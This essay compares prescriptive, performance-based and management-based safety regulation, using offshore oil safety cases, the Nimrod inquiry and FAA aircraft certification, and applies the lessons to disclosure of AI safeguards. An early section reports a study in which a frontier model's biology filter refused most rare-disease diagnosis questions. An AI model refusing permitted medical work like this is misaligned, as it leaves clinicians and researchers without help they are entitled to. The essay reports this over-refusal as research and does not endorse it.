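# Performance-based and prescriptive regulation: lessons for AI safety disclosure

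## Four ways to write a safety requirement, and where disclosure fits

Governments set binding safety requirements to keep hazardous industries from harming workers, the public and the environment. These requirements take several forms. A prescriptive requirement names the method, equipment or step a firm must use. A performance-based requirement sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based requirement makes a firm analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it. Governments have used all three for decades in fields such as oil and gas, food and chemicals. Some now also require artificial intelligence companies to report on their safety measures, and must decide whether a company has to describe how it built a safety measure or only state that it has dealt with the risk.

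A developer is a company that trains an AI model and releases it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Such a model can help a scientist develop a medicine, but the same knowledge could help someone else make a biological weapon. A mitigation is a measure that lowers this kind of risk. For example, the developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or screen its inputs and outputs. Anthropic screens Fable 5 with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect requests for risky biology work. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model handles it instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

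In August 2026 Anthropic changed this filter and published *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which reports both an outcome and a method. The outcome was that, in the company's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent, while the classifier still generally fired on harmful and "dual-use" content (knowledge with both good and harmful uses). The method was to rewrite the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, ask internal and external experts to comment, produce new training data from the revised rules, then retrain the classifier and check it. The company also disclosed that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

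Outsiders had already tried to work out what the filter was doing from its results alone. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) put eight sets of medical and biological questions to the model, which refused between 8.0 and 99.4 per cent of each set. The highest rate came from a test of rare-disease diagnosis, in which the model refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. The team tried five explanations, and only the area of disease fitted well. Even that had exceptions, as the model answered two of three Marfan syndrome cases in the same subset and refused the other.

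A method description would have narrowed that search, and it also gives outsiders a claim to test. For example, Anthropic's release documents stated that blocked queries would pass to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Okonkwo and colleagues looked for that handover in 1,945 refusals and found no sign of it, though their evidence covers only the programming interface they used and relies on a model label they treat as a best-effort signal.

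### Two distinctions and four types of rule

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) sorts safety rules by two distinctions, which it sets out in the chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, engineering and medicine, wrote the report after the federal pipeline regulator asked it to compare prescriptive with performance-based rules.

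The first distinction is between means and ends. A rule can require an action, such as fitting a particular valve, or a result, such as keeping emissions below a limit. The second is between "micro" rules, which address one contributor to a problem, and "macro" rules, which address the problem as a whole. American car regulation has both. Hundreds of federal standards deal separately with lighting, braking, stability and other features that affect crashes. For fuel economy, the agency that issues those standards sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and lets the manufacturer decide on weight, engine size and aerodynamics.

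Crossing the two distinctions gives four types of rule, which the table applies to fire in a building.

| Type of rule | The committee's name | A rule about fire |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Micro-means | Fit a self-closing fire door of a stated grade at every stairwell. |
| Performance-based | Micro-ends | Show that everyone inside can get out within a stated time. |
| Management-based | Macro-means | Study how fire could start and spread in this building, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan and revise it every year. |
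| General duty or liability | Macro-ends | Keep the building free of recognised fire hazards, and pay for the harm if a fire injures people. |

An inspector can verify the fire doors by looking at them, but an owner who knows a better way to hold back smoke has to fit the doors anyway. The evacuation rule, the committee's own example, lets the owner choose between wider stairs and better alarms. Somebody then has to run a drill or trust a simulation to check compliance, and a firm may meet the test while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. The management rule suits an unusual building whose dangers only its owner understands, but the inspector has to judge the quality of the owner's thinking. People in the offshore industry call safety paperwork with little relation to practice "pencil-whipping". The general duty needs no routine inspection, but it takes effect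 after the fire, and an owner who expects insurance or bankruptcy to limit the loss may take the risk.

The boundaries between the types are not sharp. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) compares two possible rules about plants beside railway lines. One would require the railway to keep the plants from becoming a fire hazard, and the other to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both rules specify a result, but the second leaves the railway far less to decide. A required result can also be so strict that only one technology will achieve it. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut an engine-emission limit by nearly 90 per cent in 2007, most engine makers had to adopt catalytic converters. The National Academies pointed out that such a limit constrains a firm, for the time being, as much as an order to fit the device would.

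### Why the usual labels mislead

The committee set out to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" regulation but ended up avoiding both words as categories. In its hearings, different people described the same rules as risk-based, goal-based, principle-based, management-based and performance-based. Some used "prescriptive" for any rule that left a firm little room, including strict performance limits, and the word often implies disapproval.

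The term "performance-based" caused the most confusion. The pipeline regulator uses it for its "integrity management" rules, which require operators to set up programmes to find and repair defects. These rules prescribe management activity but do not require operators to keep failures below any stated number. Many committee members began the study mistakenly believing that such rules demanded particular safety results, as did some of the people who briefed them.

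The committee gave two reasons why people mislabel management-based rules as performance-based. The first is that both kinds of rule leave firms a good deal of freedom. The second, which the committee offered only as a surmise, is that the word "performance" wins political support. A presidential order from the 1990s, still in force when the committee wrote, directed federal agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible, so a proposal with that label is probably easier to get approved.

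The mistake matters because the label implies that somebody is holding the firm to a level of safety. That is hard to do for rare catastrophes, because a long period without one may reflect good rules or good luck. The same confusion could arise in AI. Laws in California and New York require developers to write a frontier AI framework that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A duty to write and follow such a document is management-based. A reader who mistakes it for a performance standard will wrongly assume that it guarantees a level of safety.

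### When each type fits

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), the best-known account of how to choose among these types, predates the committee's scheme. It starts from the three stages at which a government can intervene in a firm's work. Management-based rules apply to how the firm plans, prescriptive rules (which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based) to what it does, and performance-based rules to its outputs. Any of the three would work if a government could research, monitor and enforce at no cost. Because it can't, the choice depends on which type keeps those costs lowest.

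Two conditions matter most in their analysis:

- **How alike the firms are.** If most firms run similar operations, and their technology is stable over time, a regulator can find one good method and require it of everyone. The more the firms differ, or the faster their methods change, the worse a single method will fit.
- **How well the regulator can measure results.** If it can measure the harm, or something that tracks the harm closely, it can set a limit and leave the rest to the firm. The measure may be indirect. A regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs without a detector on the chimney.

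Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based rules when firms differ and results are hard to measure, because neither a required method nor a required result works well in those conditions. Firms know more than the government about their own risks, but they have too little reason to spend money on that knowledge or to share it. A duty to plan is meant to give them that reason. The argument holds only if the regulator can get firms to include the public's goals in their plans and then carry the plans out.

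Pipelines show that the conditions can favour different types of requirement within one industry. Engineers understand external corrosion well, and a weak electric current prevents it on almost any steel pipe, so the regulator prescribes that method. To keep pipes from bursting, the regulator sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the designer choose the steel and wall thickness. The danger from excavators and ploughs depends on who lives and works nearby, so operators must write their own damage-prevention programmes, in addition to a compulsory call-before-you-dig system.

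The National Academies added the regulator's capacity to the list of conditions. When the pipeline agency extended integrity management to local gas networks, many small utilities complained that they lacked the engineers for it and would rather be told exactly what to do. The agency struggled too, because its inspectors were used to checklists, auditing a management programme takes different skills, and private firms paid better.

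All this can guide judgement, but it falls well short of proof. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, co-wrote the 2003 article and sat on the Academies' committee, and the four-type table adapts his earlier work, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other. The committee also complained that claims about the merits of each type are too often anecdotal.

Applied to frontier AI, the two conditions point towards management-based rules, though less clearly than the theory might suggest. Developers are alike in some respects, since several of them screen for dangerous biology, but their methods change. Anthropic, for example, replaced its biology classifier within two months of launch. Some results are easy to measure. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol with benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* notes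 that the best performers correctly refuse more than 90 per cent of the high-risk ones. A regulator could easily write that figure into a rule. But a refusal rate is only a proxy for what matters, whether the model makes a biological attack more likely, and that is hard to measure because nobody can count attacks that did not happen.

### Using a method and describing it

A duty to describe a method, unlike a duty to use a particular one, leaves the choice of method to the firm and requires the firm to explain it. If Anthropic had relied on filtered training data instead of a classifier, the same duty to describe its mitigation would have applied, and Anthropic could have met it equally well.

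Coglianese and Lazer classify disclosure by its purpose, and neither they nor the Academies treat it as a fifth type of rule. If lawmakers want an informed public, information is the goal, and the regulator still has to decide how to obtain it, for instance by dictating the wording of a label. If lawmakers want managers to pay attention to the harm their firm may cause, a disclosure rule is an elementary form of management-based regulation, because any planning requires gathering information. An AI disclosure law may well serve both purposes.

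Disclosure can also accompany any type of rule. In the building example, an owner under the fire-door rule may certify that the doors comply, or may submit their make, positions and test certificates. Under the evacuation rule, the owner may report the evacuation time, or may report how many people took part in the drill, when it was held and which exits were open. Under the management rule, the owner may confirm that a plan exists or submit the plan itself. Even under a general duty, an owner could be asked to list the precautions taken, and where liability depends on fault, a court will want that list after a fire. For the first three types, the National Academies recommended that regulators decide what paperwork should document a required method, what reports should document a result, and whether firms should submit their plans or keep them on file.

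A state can require firms only to describe their plans. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to analyse that use, plan how to reduce it and send planning reports to the state. As Coglianese and Lazer explain, the law does not require a firm to carry out its plan. It also treats the plans as proprietary, so the public never sees them.

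Requiring developers to describe their methods therefore does not dictate those methods, but it is open to the objection that developers may not be candid. The Academies' committee warned that if regulators punish firms harshly for departing from their own plans, firms will write less ambitious ones, and that fear that a plan will turn up in a lawsuit can have the same effect. A developer that expects its description to be used against it has the same reason to keep the description vague.

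Developers already publish safety statements that vary in detail, some of them in system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and risks. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company put safeguards in place "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, mentions safeguards that prevent "certain tasks" in fields such as biology. Both are outcome statements. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* gives more detail about what its filter does. Monitors watch every product that uses a frontier model, block responses that look unsafe, and trigger automated review, with human reviewers where needed. A law that requires only a report on mitigations lets the developer decide whether to include how it trained the filter and how often the filter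 misses.

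## Offshore safety cases: the operator argues that the installation is safe

Since the end of November 1995, it has been unlawful to operate an oil or gas installation in British waters without a safety case that the regulator has accepted. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The company that runs the installation must write the safety case, explaining how the company looked for dangers and what it did about them. The requirement is management-based, and a company cannot meet it merely by stating that the risks are under control.

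### Why Britain gave up detailed rules

Britain tried two other approaches before safety cases, and a disaster exposed the weaknesses of each. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) traces the history. When Britain opened its seabed to exploration in 1964, officials copied the 1935 licence terms for drilling on land, and the minister told companies to follow an industry code of safe practice. The code had no legal force. The minister's only sanction was to revoke a company's licence, which was far too severe for most breaches, and the licence did not bind the subcontractors who did much of the work. In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem sank and thirteen people died.

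The inquiry into that loss recommended a detailed statutory code, even though its members thought generalisations about such a large and complex industry could be "both inapt and dangerous". Parliament passed an enabling Act in 1971 and left the details to regulators, who could in theory update regulations faster than Parliament could amend a statute. The regulators issued their first substantive health and safety rules in 1976, more than ten years after the Sea Gem sank, and did not complete the set until 1980. The rules on well control, which deal with blowouts, came last, when several of the North Sea's largest fields were already in production.

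On land, Britain had meanwhile moved away from detailed rules. A committee under Lord Robens concluded in 1972 that such rules had produced too much law, some of it irrelevant to real problems, and had led people to think of safety as the government's job. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 therefore set broad duties for employers and put a single regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in charge. Offshore, ministers applied parts of the new Act on top of the detailed regulations and left enforcement with the Department of Energy, which also issued the drilling licences.

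On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 men. Maintenance workers had left a job on a piece of equipment unfinished, and the permit system failed to warn the next shift. When that shift used the equipment, gas escaped and exploded. The first explosion disabled the fire controls, and two neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to pump oil and gas into the pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha.

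Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, found that the operator, Occidental, was unprepared for a major emergency and that its staff often ignored the permit system. He called the government's inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". He recommended that HSE take over offshore safety, that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and that goals replace prescriptive regulations as far as possible, with non-binding guidance on how to meet them. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

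Cullen thought prescriptive rules encouraged people to comply with the rulebook instead of looking for the dangers of their particular workplace. He also thought the rules were badly suited to accidents in which several components interact, as they had on Piper Alpha. But he did not want to abolish all of them, and Britain kept some, such as a minimum number of escape routes on a platform.

### One safety case, from first draft to revision

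A company that wants to run a production platform must first identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak near a source of ignition, and then evaluate the risk. For a complicated and serious hazard, it may need a quantified risk assessment, which estimates how often an accident would happen and how many people it would kill. HSE accepts simpler methods for lesser hazards. Since 2006, it has urged companies to do more of this work themselves and rely less on consultants. The company must also consult the workers' safety representatives, though it does not have to adopt their proposals.

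Next, the company must show that it has reduced the risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Roughly, this means it must take a further precaution unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk removed. The safety case regulations do not set an acceptable level of risk, so the company has to propose one and defend it.

Evacuation shows how goals and detailed standards work together. The regulation requires only that the platform have the means for a safe evacuation. HSE's code of practice recommends enclosed motor lifeboats with places for 150 per cent of the people on board, unless the operator can justify another standard. The company in this example would therefore count as compliant if it fitted 150 places. The National Academies found that operators often meet a goal by promising to follow a detailed industry standard, so a regime of goals can contain a lot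 of prescription that firms have chosen for themselves.

The company then submits the document to HSE, where specialists in fields such as well engineering and emergency planning read it. They may challenge a decision, typically by asking for more detail or a better justification, and the law directs them to help the company improve its case. HSE charges for their time. If HSE accepts the case, the company has to do what it promised there, and failing to follow the procedures can be a criminal offence.

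The safety case must include a scheme for verifying that the company has identified its safety-critical elements and put controls in place. These elements are the parts of an installation that prevent or limit a major accident, such as emergency valves, and can include computer programs. HSE expects companies to verify their own compliance between its inspections, either internally or through a third party.

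HSE usually announces an inspection in advance and sends a team of specialists for two or three days. In 2015 it carried out 135 planned inspections on 104 installations. Through these and 92 investigations, HSE found more than 750 cases of non-compliance, but it issued only 35 enforcement notices because it had settled the rest in other ways. American inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico instead make short visits, some unannounced, to check particular rules, and in 2016 they issued 2,400 notices.

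The company has to keep its safety case up to date for as long as the platform operates. The first regulations, in 1992, made companies resubmit every safety case after three years. HSE found that each round achieved less than the one before, and in 2005 it replaced resubmission with a thorough review every five years. HSE must still accept any change that makes the safety case materially different. Britain updated the regulations again in 2015, after the European Union adopted a directive on offshore safety.

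Norway had switched to goal-based regulation earlier than Britain, after the Alexander L. Kielland disaster of 1980. As the National Academies described the Norwegian system in 2018, an operator needed the regulator's consent before it began an activity such as exploration drilling. The application had to describe the operator's risk analyses, their results and the measures based on them, and include a statement from the employees' elected representatives. The regulator also stationed specialists at the operators' onshore control rooms, where they could check whether a company was doing what it had promised.

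### What the operator must describe, and to whom

HSE does not require a specific format, but it recommends a self-contained document that states the main arguments clearly and supports them with "particulars". For a well-control system, these include lists of the equipment, drilling fluids and cement that the operator will use. Officials and industry representatives told the National Academies' committee that most safety cases run to several hundred pages. Much of that length comes from technical appendices that justify the methods for identifying, assessing and managing risks.

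This is a very full method description, but it is written for the regulator. The public cannot read the safety cases that HSE has accepted. Even the committee could not obtain one, and had to use a document for a decommissioned rig in another North Sea country instead. British and Norwegian officials tolerated this secrecy for the sake of a cooperative relationship with the companies. But a speaker from a North Sea coastal community told the committee that operators might have too much freedom to decide which risks to reduce.

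### Evidence from the first safety cases

HSE published its first assessment, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), while it was still working through the first round of safety cases. The evaluation drew on five studies, two of which HSE did from its own records. A research company at Aberdeen University did the other three: a survey of managers at 21 companies, a survey of the same companies' costs, and a questionnaire that 1,102 offshore workers returned.

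The managers generally approved of the regulations. But only nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. Among the workers, 72 per cent said compulsory safety cases made them more confident that risks were being managed or reduced. Some of that confidence may have rested on a misunderstanding, since almost one in four thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and more than one in five thought HSE wrote it.

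The regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, at the low end of HSE's forecast. Companies could quantify only small financial benefits at that stage, though all of them said there were others they could not quantify.

HSE also tried to estimate the effect on deaths. It chose 13 safety cases that contained enough figures and added up the expected deaths per year on those installations. The total would fall from four to 1.19, or by about 70 per cent, once the companies had made their planned improvements. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. These figures are predictions from the safety cases, which the companies had written to win acceptance, and HSE warned that the regulations were probably not the only reason for the work. The study is decent evidence that companies found serious problems on old platforms, but it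 can't show that fewer people died.

HSE's records of its own reviews are more persuasive. By the end of March 1995, its specialists had raised 13 issues that a company had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might have prevented acceptance. In a limited sample of all the issues raised, almost 45 per cent concerned engineering and a further 40 per cent hazard analysis and risk assessment. Companies responded by installing or modifying equipment, redoing risk assessments and improving the fire protection of escape routes. The specialists could make these objections because the companies had described their engineering and analysis instead of only asserting that the platform was safe.

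### What inspectors found ten years later

In 2004 HSE began a large inspection programme, Key Programme 3, to check whether operators were maintaining their safety-critical equipment. Low oil prices in the 1990s had led companies to cut staff and maintenance, and two workers had died in 2002 as a direct result of equipment failures. Many installations had also reached or passed the end of their intended working life. *Ageing and life extension of offshore installations* describes HSE's separate programme on ageing, Key Programme 4.

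Over three years the inspectors covered nearly 100 installations belonging to 33 companies. According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, they worked from standard templates in teams of three, normally two specialists and a regulatory inspector. They marked each topic green for compliance, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, and red for a major failing. A central committee then reviewed the reports and gave each platform one overall mark per topic. The programme is much stronger evidence than the 1995 surveys because inspectors looked at the equipment and tested some of it.

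Inspectors rated the physical state of the plant as "poor" at more than half the sites and found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, according to Safety and Health Practitioner's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009). The main structures and the main equipment containing oil and gas were in reasonable condition, but valves and other secondary parts were deteriorating. Mobile drilling rigs did better than fixed platforms overall. But even on the rigs, there was serious cause for concern about the fire-deluge systems and the doors and ventilation of the refuges where crews would shelter, all of which had been issues on Piper Alpha.

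Powell (2008), the head of HSE's offshore division, noted two weaknesses in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* that matter for the design of a disclosure rule. First, some companies had set performance standards too general to measure. A company might apply the same standard to all its installations even though their equipment differed, so its onshore managers could not tell whether a safety-critical element was good enough. A technician can test a more specific standard, such as a maximum closing time for a valve. Second, many companies claimed in their safety cases that continuous improvement had made their safety management better than average, but few had a formal structure for improvement. HSE had to accept a safety case before an installation could operate, so its reviewers had evidently accepted cases that contained such claims.

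Powell attributed the better record of mobile rigs largely to commercial incentives and inspections rather than to their safety cases. Owners had a reason to keep the rigs in good condition because they could resell them, whereas fixed platforms had no comparable resale value. A rig that was out of order also earned nothing. Clients inspected rigs before and during each hire, and classification rules required regular structured inspections.

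Paterson concludes that the safety case approach was sound but that companies and HSE had applied it badly. He argues mainly that regulators could never keep detailed rules up to date for this industry, but can look for risks that a company has overlooked. He accepts that the freedom this gives companies also lets them neglect maintenance to save money. I think this weakness matters more than he allows, because each of these installations had a safety case while its equipment decayed, and the problem was not exposed until inspectors visited the platforms.

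Conditions improved slowly after the inspections. Oil & Gas IQ's *Asset integrity management in today's UK industry* reports that escapes of oil and gas, which can lead to a major fire, did not decline between 2006 and 2008, but that major and significant escapes fell by 17.5 per cent in 2008/09.

### The dispute over accident rates

In 2011 the safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil and gas, had experienced "much higher accident rates". If true, this would be a powerful argument against safety cases. Peter Wilkinson replied in *"The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation": A review* that Leveson gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support the claim. Wilkinson has a stake, since he helped HSE develop the offshore regime in the 1990s and later became the main designer of Australia's offshore regulator.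 But his complaint is fair, because a claim of higher accident rates needs a comparison, and offshore drilling may be more dangerous than other work under any kind of regulation.

Wilkinson's own data do not prove the opposite, because the HSE series he cites starts in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, and so allows no comparison of before and after. In any case, injury figures for falls and cuts are a poor guide to a company's risk of an explosion. Major accidents are the right measure, but they are too rare to support a firm conclusion.

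Statistics can at least show whether the warning signs of a major accident are becoming more or less common. Norway's regulator combines incidents such as gas leaks, fires and well-control problems in a weighted indicator, which it used to estimate that the risk of a major accident had fallen by about half in the decade before the National Academies' report. The indicator can't separate the effect of the regulations from that of better technology or other changes in the industry.

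Leveson also raised the problem of confirmation bias, since people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Wilkinson agrees, and relies on a well-qualified regulator to challenge the operator's argument. They differ more sharply over prescription. Leveson compared safety cases with the American nuclear submarine programme. Wilkinson answers that the programme's detailed rules suit submarines because one organisation runs them and they come in only a few classes, whereas many companies run offshore installations of very different designs.

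Habli, Alexander and Hawkins develop safety-case methods at the University of York, where researchers helped to establish the modern form of the safety argument, but in *Safety Cases* they too call the evidence base for the value of safety cases "poor". The most relevant work they found was a review of published literature and interviews in which practitioners assessed their own practice, and they regard reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Stronger evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish safety cases or share data, and nobody can afford to build the same complex system twice to compare two methods.

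Habli and colleagues want researchers to ask whether a safety case does more good than other uses of the same money. They don't conclude that safety cases fail. They also want researchers to test competing explanations of how a safety case changes what engineers do. One possibility is that writing it forces engineers to understand their system better. If so, a company that hires consultants to write the document, or generates it automatically, may lose much of the benefit.

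### How a safety case becomes a paper exercise

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft shows how badly the process can go wrong. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a very hot pipe, in a part of the aircraft without a fire suppression system. The danger came from design changes dating back to about 1969.

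*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Military rules had made safety cases compulsory in 2002, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had worked on one for the Nimrod from 2001 to 2005. That safety case cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

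His executive summary, which a training company has republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures at each stage. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The Ministry's team did not read them carefully and later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

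Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. He restated twelve of them in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017):

- The documents were too long and repetitive.
- Their language was obscure.
- They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.
- For older equipment, they often just collected design paperwork from decades before.
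- Outside consultants wrote them, sometimes without ever having seen the equipment.
- The people who operated and maintained the equipment had too little say.
- The cost was out of proportion to the risks.
- The authors treated old aircraft as if they were still in their original condition.
- The authors wrote to satisfy a requirement and gave customers the answer they wanted.
- Auditors checked the process and ignored the substance.
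- The authors set out to prove that the equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.
- Nobody used or updated the documents once they were complete.

Several of these faults come from too much description, so a rule that simply demands more detail could make them worse by making the hazard that matters harder to find. But the people who were supposed to check the work on the Nimrod's safety case had the reports and did not read them properly, so the lack of a shorter summary does not explain its failure.

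Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short, give operators and maintainers a major role and rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would stop assuming safety. He also called for an independent airworthiness authority. Wilkinson calls the Nimrod safety case a seriously flawed model and objects to Leveson's heavy reliance on it. The offshore regime has the separate regulator that the armed forces lacked, but an outside regulator does not prevent all of these faults. Lord Cullen found some of the same faults on the railways when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

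Cullen's solution to overlong safety cases is useful for anyone drafting a disclosure rule. He said a railway safety case need only identify the methods a company used to assess and control each risk, and show where the details could be found. A regulator can then read a short document and still trace any claim to the work behind it.

American regulators met the same problem in the Gulf of Mexico after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when they began to require offshore operators to run safety management programmes. Operators often cared more about the documents than about applying them, and tended to adopt standard programmes that did not fit their installations. At first the regulator let companies audit themselves. When that proved insufficient, it required third-party audits, but it lacked the capacity to accredit the auditors, so it gave that job to a centre run by the American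 Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association.

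## Aircraft certification: a stated goal with approved methods

British offshore operators have to propose and defend an acceptable level of risk, but in aviation the regulator sets that level. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, states how rare each kind of system failure must be and leaves the design to the manufacturer. It also publishes methods for showing that a design complies. A manufacturer must meet this requirement and many others to obtain a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design.

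### The goal and the approved methods

Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations covers system failures in large airliners. Its current text, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, requires that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A failure condition, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, is the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in or near it. The rule does not specify how many pumps or computers to install.

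Guidance in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) attaches approximate numbers to the rule.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

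The manufacturer lists what each system does, considers how it could fail and classes the effects by severity. It then has to show that each failure condition is rare enough, usually by analysis and, where necessary, by tests on the ground, in a simulator or in flight. The guidance includes several methods of analysis, such as the fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

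These are accepted means of compliance. A manufacturer may propose others, and the FAA advises it to seek agreement on them early. Following the guidance does not guarantee approval, because the FAA can ask for more evidence if it learns that the accepted method would not achieve compliance in a particular case.

The FAA exempts evacuation slides and emergency lighting from this approach because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the probability of a failure that matters. It instead requires particular design features or reliability tests for this equipment.

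### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should occur less than once in 10 million flight hours. Adding up the probabilities of every such failure proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally, which limited each condition to one occurrence in a billion flight hours.

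The limit therefore applies to one failure condition, and an aircraft may have many. It is also based on a rough estimate and a convenient round number. The FAA keeps the limit because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable service record. The agency warns manufacturers not to rely on the number alone, and a calculated probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

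### Why testing cannot prove it

A manufacturer could try to prove the figure by flying the aircraft for long enough. If a failure occurs at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

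To show a failure rate below one per billion hours, the manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to reach that total. They would have to fly in realistic conditions and keep the same design throughout, since a change to the relevant system would restart the count.

The same arithmetic limits tests of AI safeguards. A filter that blocks all 300 dangerous prompts in a test could still miss 1 per cent of such prompts, and even that bound holds only if the test prompts resemble the ones attackers would use.

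For mechanical and electrical parts, engineers get round the problem by combining the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to measure. A test programme can measure the failure rate of a pump that fails once in 100,000 hours. If two such pumps fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But one fire or one maintenance mistake could disable both, so the FAA's guidance asks for separate studies of causes that the two might share.

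This method does not work for software. Two computers running the same program contain the same mistakes, so the second one offers no protection against them. Engineers also cannot test every state of a complex system, because there are too many and some are unknown. For such systems the FAA accepts "development assurance", planned and documented work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. This work should be more rigorous when the possible effect of an error is worse.

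For software, the accepted standard is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts programs into five levels by how severe the effects of a failure could be. The top level has 71 objectives, and the level for failures with minor effects has 26. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. At the top level, they must also show that their tests exercised every condition in every decision in the program, and people who did not produce the work must do many of the checks.

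A developer that meets all 71 objectives still has no measured failure rate for its software. The regulator accepts the records because careful work should leave fewer errors, and because it has no way to count the errors that remain. A claim that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would be worthless on its own because nobody could check it, so a rule that sets a numerical result for software has to rely on evidence about how the software was developed.

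### Methods that went out of date

The FAA took 36 years to replace the June 1988 edition of this guidance, although keeping methods out of the rule should make them easier to update. A working group recommended changes to the rule and guidance in 2001. European regulators adopted them in October 2003, according to NIST's *FAA Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B* (2024), but the FAA did not do so until August 2024. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international examination of how the FAA certified that aircraft, criticized the delay for letting manufacturers use "geriatric guidance".

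The earlier wording of the rule, in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, was also weaker because it required catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable without expressly ruling out single failures as a cause. The principle that no single failure may cause a catastrophic one was in the guidance and is now in the rule.

Congress forced a more thorough change for small aircraft. The old rules, known as Part 23, sorted aircraft by weight and engine type, which had once been a fair guide to their complexity. Many requirements were based on the technology of earlier decades. A company with a design the rules did not cover, such as an electric aircraft, had to negotiate special conditions with the FAA. Congress passed the Small Airplane Revitalization Act in 2013, and the rewritten Part 23 took effect in August 2017.

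The new Part 23 mostly states goals. The FAA accepts detailed standards, many written by ASTM International, as ways to meet those goals. A company may also propose its own method. When technology changes, ASTM can revise a standard and the FAA can accept the revision without amending the regulation.

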